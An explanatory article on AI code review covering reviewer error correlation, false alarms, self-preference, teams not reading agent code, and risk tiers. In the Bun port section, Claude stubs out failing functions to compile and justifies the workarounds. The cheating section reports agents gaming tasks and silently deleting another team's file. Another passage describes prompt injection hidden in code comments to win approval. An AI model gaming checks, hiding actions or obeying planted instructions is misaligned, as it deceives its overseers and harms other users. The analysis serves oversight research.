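A reviewer with 16 minutes for a change has little time to read the agent's log as well as the diff. Another AI system can read both, and 47% of respondents to the LeadDev survey let agents review their own code. How much this helps depends on whether the second system finds faults the first missed and how often it objects to correct code.

### From a pull request to a list of findings

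Anthropic sells a version of the review system that it uses on its own code. According to the service's documentation, *Code Review*, a review can start when someone opens a pull request, after each update to it, or on request. Several agents working in parallel then read the diff and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of problem.

A verification step checks each candidate finding against what the code does and discards false alarms. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. It labels a finding "important" if it is a bug the author should fix before merging, "nit" if it is a minor issue, and "pre-existing" if the bug was already in the codebase. The engineer can open each comment to see the reasoning behind it. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

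The service doesn't approve or block pull requests, so a team that wants important findings to stop a merge has to set up that rule itself. By default, the agents look for bugs that would break the product and don't comment on missing tests. They might not flag, for example, that the invoice change lacks a test for accounts that cover several companies.

Besides the code, the agents read two kinds of instruction file. One contains general rules for the project, and the other has rules only for reviews, such as a requirement that every database query be limited to one customer's data. A line in either file saying that some accounts have several companies might be enough for an agent to question the tax number. Without it, the agent would have to work this out from other parts of the codebase.

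A review can also fail without anyone noticing. If it crashes or times out, the service doesn't retry automatically, and the team can still merge the change. The error appears in the status message, but an engineer who looks only for comments will see none, just as after a clean review. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a small study of reviews by a second company's model, describes a similar problem, in which a cancelled review could still count as complete. It argues that a system should have to show that the reviewer received all the material and returned a usable answer.

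### Anthropic's results

Before Anthropic introduced its code review system, 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the service, reports that 54% did afterward. Clinton links the increase to growing confidence in the findings, since the agents must now write a proof that each one is valid.

The agents found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, but in only 31% of those with fewer than 50. One finding was a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service. The engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it.

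These figures count comments, not prevented failures, and many of the additional comments could be minor. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but an engineer who thinks a finding is wrong may ignore it instead of marking it.

Clinton gives a more informative estimate, that the company's current automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had all got past the checks of the time and reached users, so catching a third would be a considerable improvement, though most would still have got through. The estimate may be too high, because the review agents can look up past incidents and Clinton doesn't say whether the team removed those records before the test. If it didn't, the agents may have had descriptions of the bugs they were supposed to find.

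### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose one reviewer misses a share m₁ of all faults and another misses a share m₂. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if their misses are independent, and positive if they miss the same flaws more often than they would by chance.

If each reviewer misses 30% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults. If ρ is 0.5, the second part of the formula adds 0.5 × 0.21, or 10.5 percentage points, so both miss 19.5%. The second reviewer then misses 65% of the faults that the first one missed, even though it misses only 30% of all faults. If ρ is 1, both miss the same 30%, so the second reviewer catches no additional faults.

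Two reviewers with nothing in common will still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easier half of the faults and 50% of the harder half. Each misses 30% overall, but both miss the same fault 13% of the time, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were uncorrelated. Shared training and shared gaps in the context can raise this correlation further.

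The share of faults that both reviewers miss can't exceed the better reviewer's miss rate. If a team replaces a reviewer that misses 30% of faults with one that misses 10%, at most 10% will get past both, however similar the two are. A stronger reviewer can therefore help about as much as a more independent one, which makes experiments with different models hard to interpret, because an improvement could come from either strength or independence.

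### Whether a different model finds different faults

Song (2026) tested this directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Claude Opus 4.6 generated ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed them under ten conditions, in 900 sessions total. The main comparison is between pairs of reviews. Each reviewer in these pairs worked in a new session and received only the finished text or code.

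| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, where no session failed | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews, but not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The mixed pair may have found more than the Claude pair because its models differed or because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Song acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

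In Song's mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They actually both missed 65, which gives a ρ of about 0.31 in the formula.

The data have several problems. Song excluded 14 failed sessions and a run of 30 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work in the original conversation. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so the reviews may not have been real. The Claude records that remain in the comparison above came from a similar process, and no raw output exists to check them against.

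Song also used an automatic matcher, which relied partly on Korean keywords, to decide whether a reviewer had found an error. Because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, the matcher may have undercounted the errors Claude found. In other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The advantage of mixed pairs therefore doesn't depend on one combination of runs, but its size is uncertain.

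For code alone, the results give little reason to prefer a different model. When GPT-5.4 also saw the original request, it found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%), but a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error (35.6% against 46.9%). GPT-5.4 was clearly better on the tutorials. Asking Claude for a second pass in the same conversation gave the lowest overall score of the ten conditions.

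A much larger study shows that models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second.

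These percentages describe what happens when two models are both wrong, not how often that occurs, so they are not values of ρ. They still matter when one model reviews another's code. A reviewer that misunderstands a tax rule in the same way as the coder will confirm the mistake, while one that misunderstands it differently may object to the code, and someone will then look into it.

More recent models show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Legal questions are very different from code review, but a majority vote among AI reviewers would also fail when most of them make the same mistake.

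*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the invoice problem. Four AI reviewers, two of them built on Anthropic models, each examined five short functions five times. Each function broke an industry rule that neither the code nor its description stated. One function ignored a medical coding rule that certain codes can't be the main diagnosis, and all 20 reviews missed the error. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught this, in all five of its reviews, and Claude stated the swapped values as correct.

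The set of faults is tiny, and Zietsman chose it to test the idea. In an earlier run, the descriptions of the functions accidentally stated the rules, and Zietsman had to remove them to make the test fair. A different model can help if it happens to know the rule, as Gemini did. But no model will have learned from its training data that this shop has accounts covering several companies, so someone has to tell the reviewer.

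### Whether models favour their own work

A reviewing model might also recognize its own code, or code from a related model, and judge it too kindly, a bias researchers call self-preference. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues found that models could recognize their own summaries and tended to prefer them. Hardware review shows signs of this bias too. *RTLReviewBench* had two models grade reviewers' explanations of bugs without knowing who wrote them, and both were more generous to explanations from their own model family, by up to nine percentage points.

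Part of the earlier evidence has a simpler explanation. The worrying cases are those in which a model prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. But a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

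self-preference = (preference for its own wrong answer) − (preference for another model's wrong answer)

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being the better ones. After subtracting the preference it showed for other models' inferior answers, only 6.8 percentage points remained, though Gemma 2 9B still favoured itself by 22.9 points in the same test. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

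In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own work. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction, such as to write everything in capitals, and a fix for each that an ordinary program had confirmed. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the fixes, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a bias of several percentage points. It also tested mid-tier models on short texts rather than code.

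Favouritism therefore seems to be a smaller problem for code review than the first studies suggested. A team can deal with it by hiding who wrote the code or by using another company's model as the reviewer. Neither step helps when the model that wrote the code and the model reviewing it both lack a relevant fact, which makes that problem harder to deal with.

### False alarms

An AI reviewer's miss rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a reviewer that rejected every change would miss no faults. False alarms waste engineers' time and lead them to ignore the reviewer's comments.

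*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on correct and faulty versions of more than 700 short programs. The models rejected many of the correct ones, and usually rejected more when they also had to explain the problem and fix it. On one collection, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain and repair. Almost half of the explanations for these mistaken rejections claimed a logic error, often without an example to show it. Another 14% relied on requirements the models had made up.

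*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) replicated the original study with six newer models and found a much smaller problem. Farrag reused the original programs and instructions, then checked whether the programs labeled correct really were. For one of the three collections, the original verification code had never run its tests. Farrag later found faults in 79 programs that had passed a first audit.

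| Correct programs rejected | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, first audit (Java programs added) | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, after further corrections | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Many of the apparent false alarms were thus correct. The figures in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. With either instruction, the newer models missed only about 1% of the faulty programs.

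The explanations and fixes have some value despite the extra alarms. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. But when they rejected a program that the first audit had classed as correct, 17.5% of their fixes broke it or didn't run. An engineer who lets the reviewer apply its fixes automatically would risk breaking working code.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when most code is good. If 95 of every 100 changes are correct, a reviewer that rejects 5.9% of correct code raises between five and six false alarms and catches about five real faults, so more than half of its objections are wrong.

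AI reviewers of hardware code vary more. *RTLReviewBench* tested 12 models on 114 pairs of chip modules, one correct and one faulty, using simulation to confirm which was which. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 was among the best, with 97.4% of its verdicts correct. Models typically raised false alarms because they misapplied rules of the hardware language or invented requirements, for example about timing.

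The order of the verdict and the reasons also mattered. When the models had to give their verdict first, their reasons sometimes led to the opposite conclusion, but they left the verdict unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasons before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. Asking for longer reasons after the verdict didn't help.

Anthropic's verification step should reduce false alarms too, provided that it tests the original code. Farrag also let OpenAI's Codex run code while reviewing 300 programs. Codex ran commands in 171 of these reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own repaired version and tested only that. Such tests could show that the repair worked but not that the original was faulty. Verification can also discard real faults that an agent suspected but couldn't demonstrate, and Anthropic hasn't published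 how often this happens.

The very low miss rates in these studies come from small, self-contained pieces of code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, judged finished changes to real Python projects and were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), an older study of functions from real projects, similarly found that GPT-4-turbo, the best of eight models, accepted half of the wrong implementations.

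One likely reason for the gap is that agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments typically submitted code after it had passed their own tests, so the remaining mistakes were ones an AI system had already failed to notice. Planted faults haven't been screened this way. In *RTLReviewBench*, models missed 28 of 504 real AI-written bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. A reviewer's score on planted faults may therefore overstate how well it will do on an agent's finished work.

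### Whether narrow reviewers have separate blind spots

Clinton gives three reasons for using several narrow review agents instead of a general one. They don't spread their effort too thinly, one agent can catch another's mistake, and they "do not share biases and blindspots". The first reason is plausible, since an agent that checks only who can read which data is less likely to get distracted by naming or the code's speed. The third is much harder to accept if the agents all run on one model. Clinton describes Claude as the main reviewer of Anthropic's code and doesn't mention reviewers from other companies.

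Giving agents different instructions changes what they look for, so one agent may notice a fault that another missed through inattention. But agents running on the same model share its knowledge. If Claude has the wrong fuel rule for jets, an agent that checks calculations and an agent that checks safety limits will probably both have it wrong.

Narrow roles also give each fault fewer chances to be noticed. Five agents with separate jobs cover more kinds of fault than one, but they don't amount to five independent checks of the same line. Suppose the agent responsible for a certain kind of fault misses 30% of them, and the other four, busy with other problems, each have a 5% chance of noticing any given one. Even if the agents' misses were independent, 0.3 × 0.95⁴, or about 24%, of those faults would get past all five.

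No published study seems to have measured how much errors overlap between agents that run on the same model with narrow instructions. The nearest evidence comes from repeated reviews with the same instructions. *RTLReviewBench* asked three models for five verdicts each on every module, and each model's five verdicts were identical for 93% to 94% of the modules. Majority voting didn't improve accuracy. In Song's experiment, two Claude sessions shared 52% of their correct findings, while Claude and another company's model shared 37% to 46%. Narrow instructions would probably reduce the overlap between Claude sessions, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

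A shared model is a particular concern if someone is trying to deceive the reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but it accepts that models from one family may share blind spots. It also warns that an attacker could persuade a reviewing agent to approve a change by hiding instructions in a comment or a name in the code. Text that persuades one copy of Claude may well persuade the others, whatever their roles.

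The paper's remedy is to require several agents, possibly on different models, to approve each change. This reduces missed faults but increases false alarms. If three independent reviewers each reject 5.9% of correct changes and all three have to approve, they will hold up about 17% of correct changes. Reviewers whose errors are correlated would hold up fewer, but they would also miss more of the same faults.

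Anthropic could test Clinton's claim by planting faults of many kinds, recording which agents found each one, and comparing the number that all of them missed with the number that independent reviewers would all be expected to miss. Clinton's team already does part of this by trying to slip malicious changes past new review agents. These agents need human approval to post comments until they have earned trust, and people later check a sample of the automated approvals. Clinton doesn't report how many of the planted changes got through.

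## Tests and enforced rules instead of reading the code

A person still has to read an AI reviewer's findings, and often the diff as well. Some engineers now skip the diff and rely on tests and on rules that a program enforces. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin said on X that his current strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". The post drew attention because Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making code easy for people to read.

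### The case for not reading

Martin's reason was that reading everything would take long enough to cancel out the agents' productivity. Instead, the agents had to satisfy what Martin called "extreme constraints". Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes the list, which includes several kinds of test, quality metrics and manual testing procedures. Some of the tests describe a situation and the expected result in structured English; for example, when a customer has no tax number, the shop holds the invoice.

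Martin also used mutation testing, which tests the tests. A program makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as deleting a line or reversing a condition, and reruns the tests after each one:

mutation score = changes that make a test fail / all changes tried

If the program tries 200 changes and 170 of them make a test fail, the score is 85%. Most of the other 30 mark places where the code could be wrong without making any test fail. The score is a stricter measure than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because a test can run a line without checking what it does.

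However, mutation testing can only alter code that exists. If the program deleted the line that fetches the tax number, a test of the invoice change would fail. But no line deals with accounts that cover several companies, so no alteration would reveal that the case is missing. The invoice change could have full coverage and a perfect mutation score and still print another company's tax number.

Martin did not stop reading altogether. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, a newsletter from a company that sells automation services, collects Martin's posts from August. Martin would run the application, then have agents diagnose the problems, fix them, audit the fixes and repair what the audit found. He advised others to read the audits very carefully, especially the parts about what the agent had not done. Agents did small tasks ten to twenty times faster than Martin could,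 but he estimated that the work went about five times faster overall after counting all the checking.

By mid-September Martin had changed his position. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes a post by Martin saying that the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated". A harness is the set of tools and rules around an agent. Martin still wasn't reading the code, but his confidence, which in July had rested on the constraints, now seemed to rest mostly on the agents. Fowler found Martin's posts "frustratingly light on detail", which makes it hard to judge either position.

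Evidence from elsewhere is also limited. In *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications and found that almost nothing had been properly measured. The exception was a comparison of eight harnesses using the same model on the same 25 tasks, in which success rates ranged from 68% to 88%, a difference of five tasks.

Goldsmith's best argument for enforced rules is a case where ordinary review failed. In June 2026, a change co-authored by GitHub's Copilot Autofix removed a safeguard from one of the data company Snowflake's public repositories. The safeguard had stopped text in a stranger's bug report from running as a command. Five days later, an agent from the security company Wiz exploited the flaw and gained read access to internal projects. Wiz could not tell whether Autofix had introduced the flaw or only failed to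 catch it, but in Goldsmith's account a person had approved a diff labelled as a fix.

Goldsmith wrote a short script that rejects any AI-authored change that deletes a line of this kind, regardless of how the change is labeled. But Goldsmith wrote the rule after learning what had gone wrong, and a team has to think of a danger before it can write a rule against it.

### Knowledge and liability when nobody has read the code

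Seemann first responded to Martin's announcement by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then conceded that people could never be sure of this by reading code either, because programmers misjudge what their own code does and even systematic reviews miss faults. He thinks software engineering depends on predictions that a test could prove wrong. For example, a person can test the prediction "The shop will hold this invoice" without seeing any code.

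This does not cover the predictions that nobody thinks to make. Seemann favours test-driven development, in which programmers write each test before the code it checks, and says that the most common mistake in it is leaving out a test. Someone reading the code has a chance of noticing the missing case, though the invoice change shows how small that chance can be.

Seemann therefore compares agents to self-driving cars, arguing that a process in which nobody reads the code only has to be better than the one it replaces, not perfect. He does not claim that agents have reached that point, but sees no inherent barrier to it. He has changed his mind since March, when he argued in *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (ploeh blog, 2026) that making models responsible for testing does not solve the problem of knowing whether software works.

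His view of liability has changed less. Even if agents made fewer mistakes than people, some faults would still reach customers, and Seemann expects a court to blame whoever approved the release. His examples include ordinary harms such as missed flights and incorrect tax bills. The March post also mentions an engineer who went to prison over the Volkswagen emissions scandal. That engineer had taken part in deliberate cheating, so the case is weak evidence of how courts would treat honest mistakes in code that nobody read.

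Seemann also expects people to take the chance that nothing will go wrong. In June 2026 Denmark approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system on condition that the driver remains responsible and pays attention. An engineer who approves code without reading it is in a similar position, responsible for each decision but playing little part in making it.

Other programmers want to keep understanding their code. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) writes that he wants to be able to explain a system under pressure without first asking an AI how it works. He also reports little success with unattended agents on code he cares about.

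### OpenAI's million lines

A team at OpenAI tried this approach on a product with real users. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that people would write no code. Codex wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and the tools that checked it. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

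The repository grew by an average of about 670 lines per pull request. In Sadowski and colleagues' study of changes at Google, the median change altered 24 lines. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, and part of the million lines was documentation, but a few engineers could hardly have read all those lines closely.

An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it and asks other agents to review it too. It keeps revising until all the reviewing agents approve the change, and often merges it itself. People may review a pull request but are not required to. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails only some of the time, the team often deals with it in a later run. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a project with less output, but that here "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

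The team was much stricter about the structure of the code. Each area of the product has the same six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code can depend on other layers in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface. Linters, programs that inspect code without running it, reject anything that breaks these rules. Codex wrote the linters too, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the error. Other rules cover naming, logging and file size. When a review comment or a user's bug report points to a wider problem, the team updates the documentation, and if that isn't enough, it turns the advice into an enforced rule.

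None of this shows whether the product works. People had to test that, and their time soon became the main limit on the team's speed. The team therefore made it possible for Codex to start a separate copy of the application for each change, with its own logs and performance measurements, and operate it through a browser. To fix a bug, Codex reproduces the failure, records a video of it, repairs the code and records a second video of the repaired version. Engineers can also set measurable targets, such as startup in under 800 milliseconds. They still choose the work, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate the outcome.

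In *Harness Engineering*, a response from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Böckeler (2026) points out that these measures mostly protect the internal quality of the code, and that Lopopolo's account doesn't explain how the team verified what the product did. This criticism is slightly too strong, because Codex did test the running application. But if Codex had made the invoice change, it could have opened an invoice, found a tax number where the ticket asked for one and recorded a convincing video of the wrong result. Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults reached users. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain software.

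OpenAI said it did not yet know how well the structure of a system written entirely by agents would hold together over years, or how the arrangement would change as models improved. It was still learning where human judgment helps most. Codex was already copying poor patterns from earlier code, so the team had to automate the clean-up. Lopopolo warned against assuming that other projects would get the same results without a similar investment in tools.

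### Projects with a better yardstick

Because the product was new, OpenAI's team had to decide what counted as correct as it went along. A mathematical proof is at the other extreme. Suppose agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number *n* greater than 2. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to read the steps. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, that terms in it such as "whole number" and "power" have their usual definitions, and that the agents added no assumptions of their own. The proof would rely on much harder concepts along the way, but even if an agent defined one of them wrongly, the checker would not accept a false conclusion.

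Few programs have such a short specification, but engineers who port software to another language can compare the new program with the working original, which is almost as useful. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Bun already had tests in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the new version. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

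Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days, and the work cost around $165,000 at list prices. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust version, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. Sumner merged the result, which added more than a million lines, once every test passed on all six platforms.

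Sumner did read some of the code. Before the port began, he spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then read the resulting guides. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the port, he checked the agents' output for problems, and when he found one, he usually changed the instructions rather than the code. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the two versions, and compared much of the Rust code with the original side by side. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried the program himself.

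The port introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before stopped working. Many came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, an agent put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of release versions, so the step ran during development but not for users. In another case, an agent changed a block size from 2,048 to 64 and left a comment saying the new value was temporary. The smaller size cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Two AI reviewers had examined every line, and the full test suite had passed.

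Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change this size, although it includes only those people had found within eight weeks of the merge. The team had fixed them all by then, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. The tests had taken years to build up, and people had decided what to test before any agent began the port. A company that has an agent write both a new program and its tests starts without that advantage.

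Comparing a port with the original program would be a less exact test for some programs than for Bun. For example, if engineers ported the software that runs a coding agent, the old and new versions could respond differently to the same request even if the port was faithful, because the model's answers vary.

The original program may also keep changing during a port, so the port can match the version it was checked against and still be out of date. Willison (2026) quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, on several attempts to have agents rewrite it in Rust. The agents needed about three weeks to convert 185,000 lines. Curl's developers made about 200 bug fixes in that time, and none of the rewrites included them.

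### When the tests share the author's mistake

New features rarely come with ready-made tests like Bun's, so agents often write the tests as well as the code. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (April 2026), Böckeler's follow-up to the response to OpenAI, divides a harness by what it is meant to protect. Ordinary programs reliably catch structural problems such as duplicated code, missing tests and forbidden dependencies, but they are much worse at catching incorrect behaviour. Most people who give their agents a lot of freedom write some kind of specification, check that the AI-written tests pass, and try the product by hand. Böckeler writes that this approach relies too much on the tests and is "not good enough yet".

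Models have improved since April, but Böckeler's other objection doesn't depend on how capable the model is. No check can show that software is correct if the person never made clear what they wanted. A stronger tester that saw only the plan's instruction to "handle missing tax numbers gracefully" could easily have written the same inadequate test.

Deriving tests from a detailed specification helps with written requirements. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) has an agent turn each specification into plain-language tests before any code exists, covering as many unusual cases as it can find. The agent then converts the tests into a script that runs without a model, so no model can invent the result. Bouchery accepts that the result is only as good as the test.

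In *Human PR Review Is Next*, William Martin (2026), a developer unrelated to the *Clean Code* debate, goes further in separating the checks from the code. He reads neither the code nor the tests line by line, but writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished product as a user would. Different models review the code, one with only the diff, one with the whole repository and one with only the specification. He reasons that "the checks can't come from the same place the code came from". He says he hasn't fully solved how to keep the requirements accurate at the speed agents work, and expects this to be the next bottleneck.

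Test environments can also contain the same mistake as the code they test. Willison describes a team whose agents build imitations of outside services, such as Slack and Jira, from their public documentation. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. But if the agent building an imitation and the agent writing the product misread the documentation in the same way, the product will work with the imitation, and the mistake won't show up until the product is used with the real service.

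### Whether agents' changes come with matching checks

A reviewer can check whether an agent's tests exist before checking whether they are right. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure whether tests exist using the V-model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a check at that level.

| What a change affects | Matching check | For the invoice change |
|---|---|---|
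| A requirement | Acceptance | Evidence that customers get the right tax number |
| Behaviour of the whole system | System test | An order followed from checkout to invoice |
| A connection between parts | Integration test | The invoice program looks up a number in the accounts program |
| The logic of one part | Unit test | The function that prints the number |

The study compared 1,454 pairs of pull requests, one by an agent and one by a person, matched by project, date and approximate size. For the first three levels, a language model looked for evidence of the work and of a check on it. For the fourth, a fixed rule looked for test files.

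Dautovi and Wu had predicted that agents would leave out the matching check more often. In the tool's results, agents left it out less often at all four levels, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, though the difference for connections between parts could have been due to chance. The gap in matched checks shrank by 34% to 60% after adjusting for the size of the change and whether it included tests or a link to an issue. At the fourth level, where the wording of a pull request couldn't influence the result, the remaining difference could also have been due to chance.

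The tool then failed the accuracy test Dautovi and Wu had set, which required it to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time. It agreed between 4% and 60% of the time, depending on the level. The two people who made the labels also barely agreed with each other (κ = 0.154, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). These results suggest that agents present their work in a way that leads a model to rate it as well tested, but they can't establish that agents test their work better than people do.

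Even an accurate count would be of limited use, because the fixed rule accepts an existing test with a suitable filename, whether or not it covers the new logic. The invoice change would count as matched under this rule because it came with a test, even though that test used accounts with one company.

### Passing a check without doing the task

An agent can also pass a check in a way that defeats the check's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. During the Bun port, Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts to compile, and it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that would compile but not do the functions' job. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours, but only because a person was watching the output.

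In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each of 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Some of the rates in the table come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

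| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A test that measured only free space would have passed.

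The differences between models are large enough to matter when a company decides which model's code to leave unread. The rates don't apply directly to everyday work, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and an ordinary pull request may offer fewer chances to cheat. If they did, a project with 1,500 pull requests would contain about 12 cheats at the lowest rate and about 60 at Claude's rate. Reviewers would have to find them among changes that had all passed their checks.

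Cheats that get through may also stay in the codebase. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an already approved test cheat in a repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times to see whether the agent would copy the cheat. Mawer tested this because a Harvard preprint had reported that 94% of agents cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In this one repository, Claude Code never copied the planted cheat, but it never removed it either.

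## Deciding which changes a person must approve

A company that can't read all of its agents' code but wants people to read some of it has to choose which changes they review. In the team of five whose agents open 50 changes a day, reviewers had about 16 minutes for each. If people had to read only 17 of the 50, they could spend 45 minutes on each in the same total time. The other 33 would be merged without a person reading them, so the team would need to choose the 17 carefully.

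Engineers already decide informally which changes a person must approve. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked respondents which AI-written changes they would accept once the automated checks had passed. Of those surveyed, 73.6% would accept code cleanup, compared with 12.1% for changes meant to improve performance.

### Risk tiers at Anthropic

Anthropic uses risk tiers to decide which changes a person must approve. According to Clinton's August account, it reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", and in some codebases a person must approve every change.

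When the tier belongs to the codebase, an author can't lower it by describing a change as minor. But the method is coarse, because a spelling correction in a critical codebase needs a person's approval and a dangerous change in a low-tier codebase doesn't. Clinton doesn't list the tiers or give the share of changes in each.

In July, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team explained the team's review rules in an interview that Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Code owners manually review every change to the most critical parts of the product, including the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the product gives the model. For many changes to the "outer layers", Claude's review is the only one.

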